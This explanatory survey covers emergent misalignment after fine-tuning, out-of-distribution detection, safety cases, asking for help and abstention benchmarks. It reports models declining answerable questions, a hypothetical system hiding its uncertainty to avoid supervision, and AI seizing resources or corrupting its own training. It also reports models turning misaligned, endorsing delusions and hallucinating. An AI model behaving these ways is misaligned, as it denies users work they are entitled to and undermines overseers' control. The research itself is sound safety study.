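Emergent misalignment seems to get worse with size, at least after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein compared GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They measured how much worse each model behaved after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, and this difference correlated with size at 0.67. After training on bad medical advice, the decline in alignment correlated with size at 0.90. Only two of the 12 open-weight models became misaligned after training on insecure code in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code also reduced alignment in GPT-4.1 and the newer Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters.

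Small models can also be affected. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3, with seven billion parameters, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice. An earlier comparison by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters suggested that larger ones were less affected, though the correlation (−0.63) could be due to chance. The opposite correlation on code depends mainly on a few very large models. If it holds, it may be because larger models draw broader lessons from a few examples, whether good or bad.

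The other shifts show no single trend. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, after refusing in chat, the 70-billion-parameter Llama made unsafe calls less often than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, but more often than Gemma 3 or Command R. Across languages, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model best combined safety with answering in the user's own language. Failures in rare languages could plausibly become less common as models learn those languages better.

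Newer generations are not always safer. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures how often chatbots endorse a user's delusions. In delusional conversations, the rate fell from 59.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 32.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose from 47.7% to 61.9% for the Flash-Lite models of the same generations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had almost the same rate as the larger Claude Opus 4.7 (11.9% and 12.3%), while Grok 4.20 had a rate of 62.3%. Among these last three models, the rate differed far more by developer than by model size.

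## Recognising unfamiliar situations and acting with caution

A system can be safe on unfamiliar inputs without performing well on them, provided it detects that they are unfamiliar and then stops, declines to answer or requests human input. For example, a tumour classifier can pass unfamiliar slides to a pathologist. Amodei and colleagues called for research on such behaviour in 2016.

### From a score to an alarm

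Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input is unlike the training data. A detector calculates a score for each input and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold.

A simple score is the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier produces a number zₖ for each class k, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

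The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class. If a classifier of cats, dogs and horses gives them raw scores of 5, 1 and 0, the maximum is 98%. If the scores are 2, 1 and 1, the maximum is 58%, and a detector with a threshold of 80% would flag the input as unfamiliar. This method can fail because the probabilities have to add up to 100% even for a picture of a teapot, and the classifier may give nearly all of that to "cat".

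Other scores measure how far an input lies from the training data in feature space. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the input in one of the network's inner layers. The Mahalanobis distance D is given by

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where μ is the average of h over the training examples of a class and Σ is their covariance matrix. With a single feature, D is just the number of standard deviations from the average. A nearest-neighbour score instead uses the distance to the closest training examples, which avoids assuming that the data form a neat cloud. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review dozens of such methods. They cite a comparison of five scores in which none was best on every dataset and model, though maximum softmax probability did best overall.

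Robots need scores that cover a whole sequence of actions. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained a simple probe to estimate the share of the task remaining from the model's internal activity. Suppose a task normally takes 100 steps, so 40% should remain after 60 steps. If the probe reads 75%, progress has stalled, and a detector that allows readings up to 30 points above the expected value would raise an alarm. This detector was competitive with detectors trained on labelled examples of unfamiliar situations.

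However, the probe's readings barely changed when the researchers replaced the object named in the instruction, for example asking for an apple instead of a pear. A robot that steadily put the wrong fruit on the plate would therefore seem to be making normal progress. A probe trained on changed instructions did react to them, but it explained only 33% of the variation in ordinary progress, compared with 95% for the original.

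### Rare cases and false alarms

A detector with a more sensitive threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags. The area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so it is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 6, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

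AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If each group's scores are normally distributed with the same variance, the detector's AUROC is 0.99. The table shows its results on 100,000 inputs.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
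|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

When one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 54 will be correct, and a person checking the alarms may soon stop looking carefully. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 familiar inputs while still catching 95% of unfamiliar ones.

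### Detectors in safety cases

Safety engineers use OOD detection as part of a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument holds only within the operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed the system for, such as certain roads and amounts of rain. A detector can warn that a vehicle has left this domain, and it can also reveal gaps in the training data within the domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign reader in a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, whereas a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images for the model to learn it.

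Engineers start work on detectors before there is a model to monitor. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector". Detectors can then help engineers find gaps and wrong labels in the training data, and their results in independent tests can serve as evidence for release. On the road, an alarm may alert a human operator or switch the vehicle to a safer mode with reduced performance. After a lasting change, such as a new road layout or new operating rules for drones, engineers may need to retrain both the model and the detector and revise the safety case.

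Hodge and colleagues include aircraft autopilots among the safety-critical systems this process applies to, though most of their examples are road vehicles and robots. They warn engineers not to treat a detector's accuracy as a level of safety, because a detector that works 99% of the time still fails often enough to cause serious hazards. A vehicle may also fail in a familiar scene, and an unfamiliar one may be harmless. Little research examines how detection errors affect the whole vehicle. Detectors have the most trouble with inputs that look much like the training data but mean something different.

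### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain answers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an input resembles the training data, while calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated forecaster can be uncertain about something familiar, such as a fair coin toss, where each side has a 50% chance. A classifier trained only on photographs may easily recognise a cartoon banana, even though the image is unlike its training data.

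Plaut distinguishes calibration from correctness prediction, which requires confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is 90% confident whenever it is right and 80% confident whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, but a confidence threshold of 85% would separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Plaut and coworkers tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. Earlier research had found that base models are well calibrated and become more so as they become more capable. In the new tests, chat models were poorly calibrated at every level of capability, but confidence still predicted correctness in both kinds of model, and more accurately in more capable ones. Plaut and coworkers conclude that the training that turns a base model into a chat model distorts information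 about uncertainty without erasing it. This matters for detecting unfamiliar situations because outsiders rarely know what a language model was trained on, so they often have to use its uncertainty as a substitute measure of unfamiliarity.

### Plaut's agenda

Plaut has built a research agenda on the idea that many safety failures are cases of misgeneralization, or wrong behaviour under distribution shift. Developers presumably would not deploy a system that had behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly later, a likely cause is a difference between training and use. One of Plaut's examples is a 2018 collision in Arizona, in which a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk.

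Plaut considers three other responses to distribution shift and finds each incomplete. Developers could train on every possible situation, but new ones keep arising. They could try to make systems always generalize correctly, but training data may not determine what is correct. If a coffee-making robot has only worked on a clear surface, nothing in its training shows whether breaking a vase that is in the way is acceptable. Or people could supervise every action, but there are too few of them and they are too slow, and an AI supervisor might misgeneralize too. Plaut therefore wants systems to detect their own uncertainty and then ask for help, or do something safe until help arrives.

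The agenda leaves out bad behaviour that also occurred in training, which developers either missed because it was rare or knew about and accepted. It also leaves out most privacy problems and the harm that can arise when agents that are each safe alone interact. Plaut adds that other methods, such as interpretability, can address some failures of generalization without dealing with distribution shift directly.

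A system with a wrong goal might also hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut accepts this limit, and intends the approach for training systems to be unsure of their objective, so that they have a reason to ask for help. It is not meant for catching systems that are already misaligned, since these may be confident in a wrong goal and have no uncertainty to report.

### Asking for help and quitting

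Plaut and coworkers tested asking for help in CoinRun, where agents had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level, and the aim was to collect more coins with few requests. Two advanced OOD detection methods did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The test levels were unusual only in the position of the coin, a small yellow object. This shift is subtler than the ones researchers usually design detectors to catch.

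The best method used no detector and had the agent ask for help with a small fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 0.5%, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has a 22% chance of asking, while one still playing after 500 steps has a 92% chance. Help therefore goes mostly to agents that are taking too long. But this works only because running past the coin does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the agent might reach it before asking for help.

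To make language models with tools more cautious, researchers told them that they could quit a task. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, and another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Mentioning the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Listing when to quit, for example if the model could not rule out harmful consequences, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. For the proprietary models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the safety gain was 0.64.

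These results come from one benchmark, and the study did not compare the option to quit with a general safety reminder. Such reminders have reduced harmful tool calls in other experiments, so the option to quit may not be what helped. Still, helpfulness fell only slightly, which suggests that these models could already recognise many risky situations and needed only an instruction to act on what they recognised.

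### Errors that cannot be undone

Most theory about learning by trial and error assumes that a system can recover from any mistake. In Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem, which drops that assumption, an agent must choose between two actions. One brings a reward of 1 at every later step and the other brings 0 for ever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent can find out only by choosing, and it cannot undo the choice.

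Plaut, Russell and others avoid this problem by adding a mentor. They assume that what an agent learns in one situation also applies to similar ones, though less reliably as the similarity falls. Their agent follows a standard learning method in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. They proved that both the number of requests for help and the total reward the agent loses compared with the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. If the agent made √T requests, for example, it would ask at 0.1% of the first million steps and 0.01% of the first 100 million.

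Liaw and Plaut proved a related result for an agent that has no mentor but can abstain, which always earns zero. They assume that the reward for acting changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. Suppose the reward is 1 in a fully familiar situation and falls by at most 2 for each unit of distance from it. Acting then cannot lose anything at a distance of 0.5 and can lose at most 3 at a distance of 2. The agent tries acting where the possible loss is small enough, stops where results are bad, and always abstains further out. Over time, its average reward approaches the best possible.

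Both proofs assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is. The failure of the detectors in CoinRun suggests that this will be hard in practice.

This kind of caution matters much less where individual mistakes do little harm. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may do badly until retraining on the new inputs corrects it, but the total harm is small because a few decisions can't matter much.

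Christiano expresses this as a limit on the total loss compared with an aligned system, which should be no more than about

ρ k √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can lose, k is the delay before retraining takes effect, measured in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, the average loss per decision is at most about 0.1 over a million decisions and 0.01 over 100 million. If a single decision could lose a million, the same limit would allow an average loss of 100,000 per decision over the first million, which is no reassurance at all. Distribution shift is therefore chiefly a danger where a few errors can do damage that later training cannot repair.

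The argument's mathematical guarantee covers only simple (convex) loss functions, and Christiano argues only informally that neural networks behave similarly. The training objective must also be right. Retraining a news recommender on clicks would help it keep up with its users' changing tastes, but would not stop it from changing those tastes. Harm can also build up through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands. Finally, the setting excludes AI systems that could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training. Christiano proposed this setting as an easier problem to solve first, and did not assume that it matches the real world.

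### Whether caution grows with capability

If more capable models were always better at knowing when not to answer, safety researchers could leave this skill to ordinary progress. Plaut's results show that more capable models have better information about their own errors, and models use such information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's confidence was a far better predictor of whether it would abstain than a question's difficulty was. A rise of 0.1 in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. But developers' training choices also affect how readily a model abstains.

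The most direct test of whether larger models are better at declining to answer found almost no effect of size. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unstated weight. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. Models given extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. These reasoning models often invented the missing facts, or expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate but generally worse at abstaining.

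Many of those questions are faulty rather than unfamiliar, but *PhantomBench* (2026) links the two. It found that a model's behaviour when asked about concepts that do not exist reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. Larger models may also abstain better than smaller ones in the same family. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found this for Qwen models answering questions about a robot's surroundings, but size was a poor predictor across different designs.

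Results for newer models are more mixed. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Their hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. Larger models knew more facts but did not reliably have lower hallucination rates. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had a rate of 26%.

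Jackson and colleagues also calculated a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The best model scored 4.8 in November 2025, and a program that never answered would have come fourth with a score of zero. By October 2026, the best score was 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the testers had removed questions that had become too easy. Frontier models have improved greatly on this measure, but in different ways. The table compares two of them, with some percentages calculated from the published scores. The last column assumes that the models' answers stay the same.

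| | Right | Wrong | Net score | Net score if a wrong answer costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | About 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | About −130 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is much more cautious than Claude Fable 5.1, although it has less knowledge. A newer model can also be less cautious than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), and their net scores were level. Anthropic describes the same change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often and gives more right and more wrong answers. Caution therefore does not simply increase with knowledge, and safety researchers can still help improve it.

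A low hallucination rate is not enough either, because a model can reach one by hardly ever answering. On an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a model with only a billion parameters.

How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when a mistake loses 1 point and 90% when it loses 9. A model that helps with a pub quiz should therefore use a lower threshold than one that recommends doses of medicine, even if the two are equally accurate.

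Some models already abstain too much. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of its factual questions. Sometimes offering the option to abstain is enough to cause this. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), GPT-5.4 nano got 61.9% of a set of answerable logic problems right when it had to choose an answer. When it could also reply that the answer was unknown, it did so on 69.4% of them, so it abstained on at least 31% of the problems despite getting them right when it had to choose.
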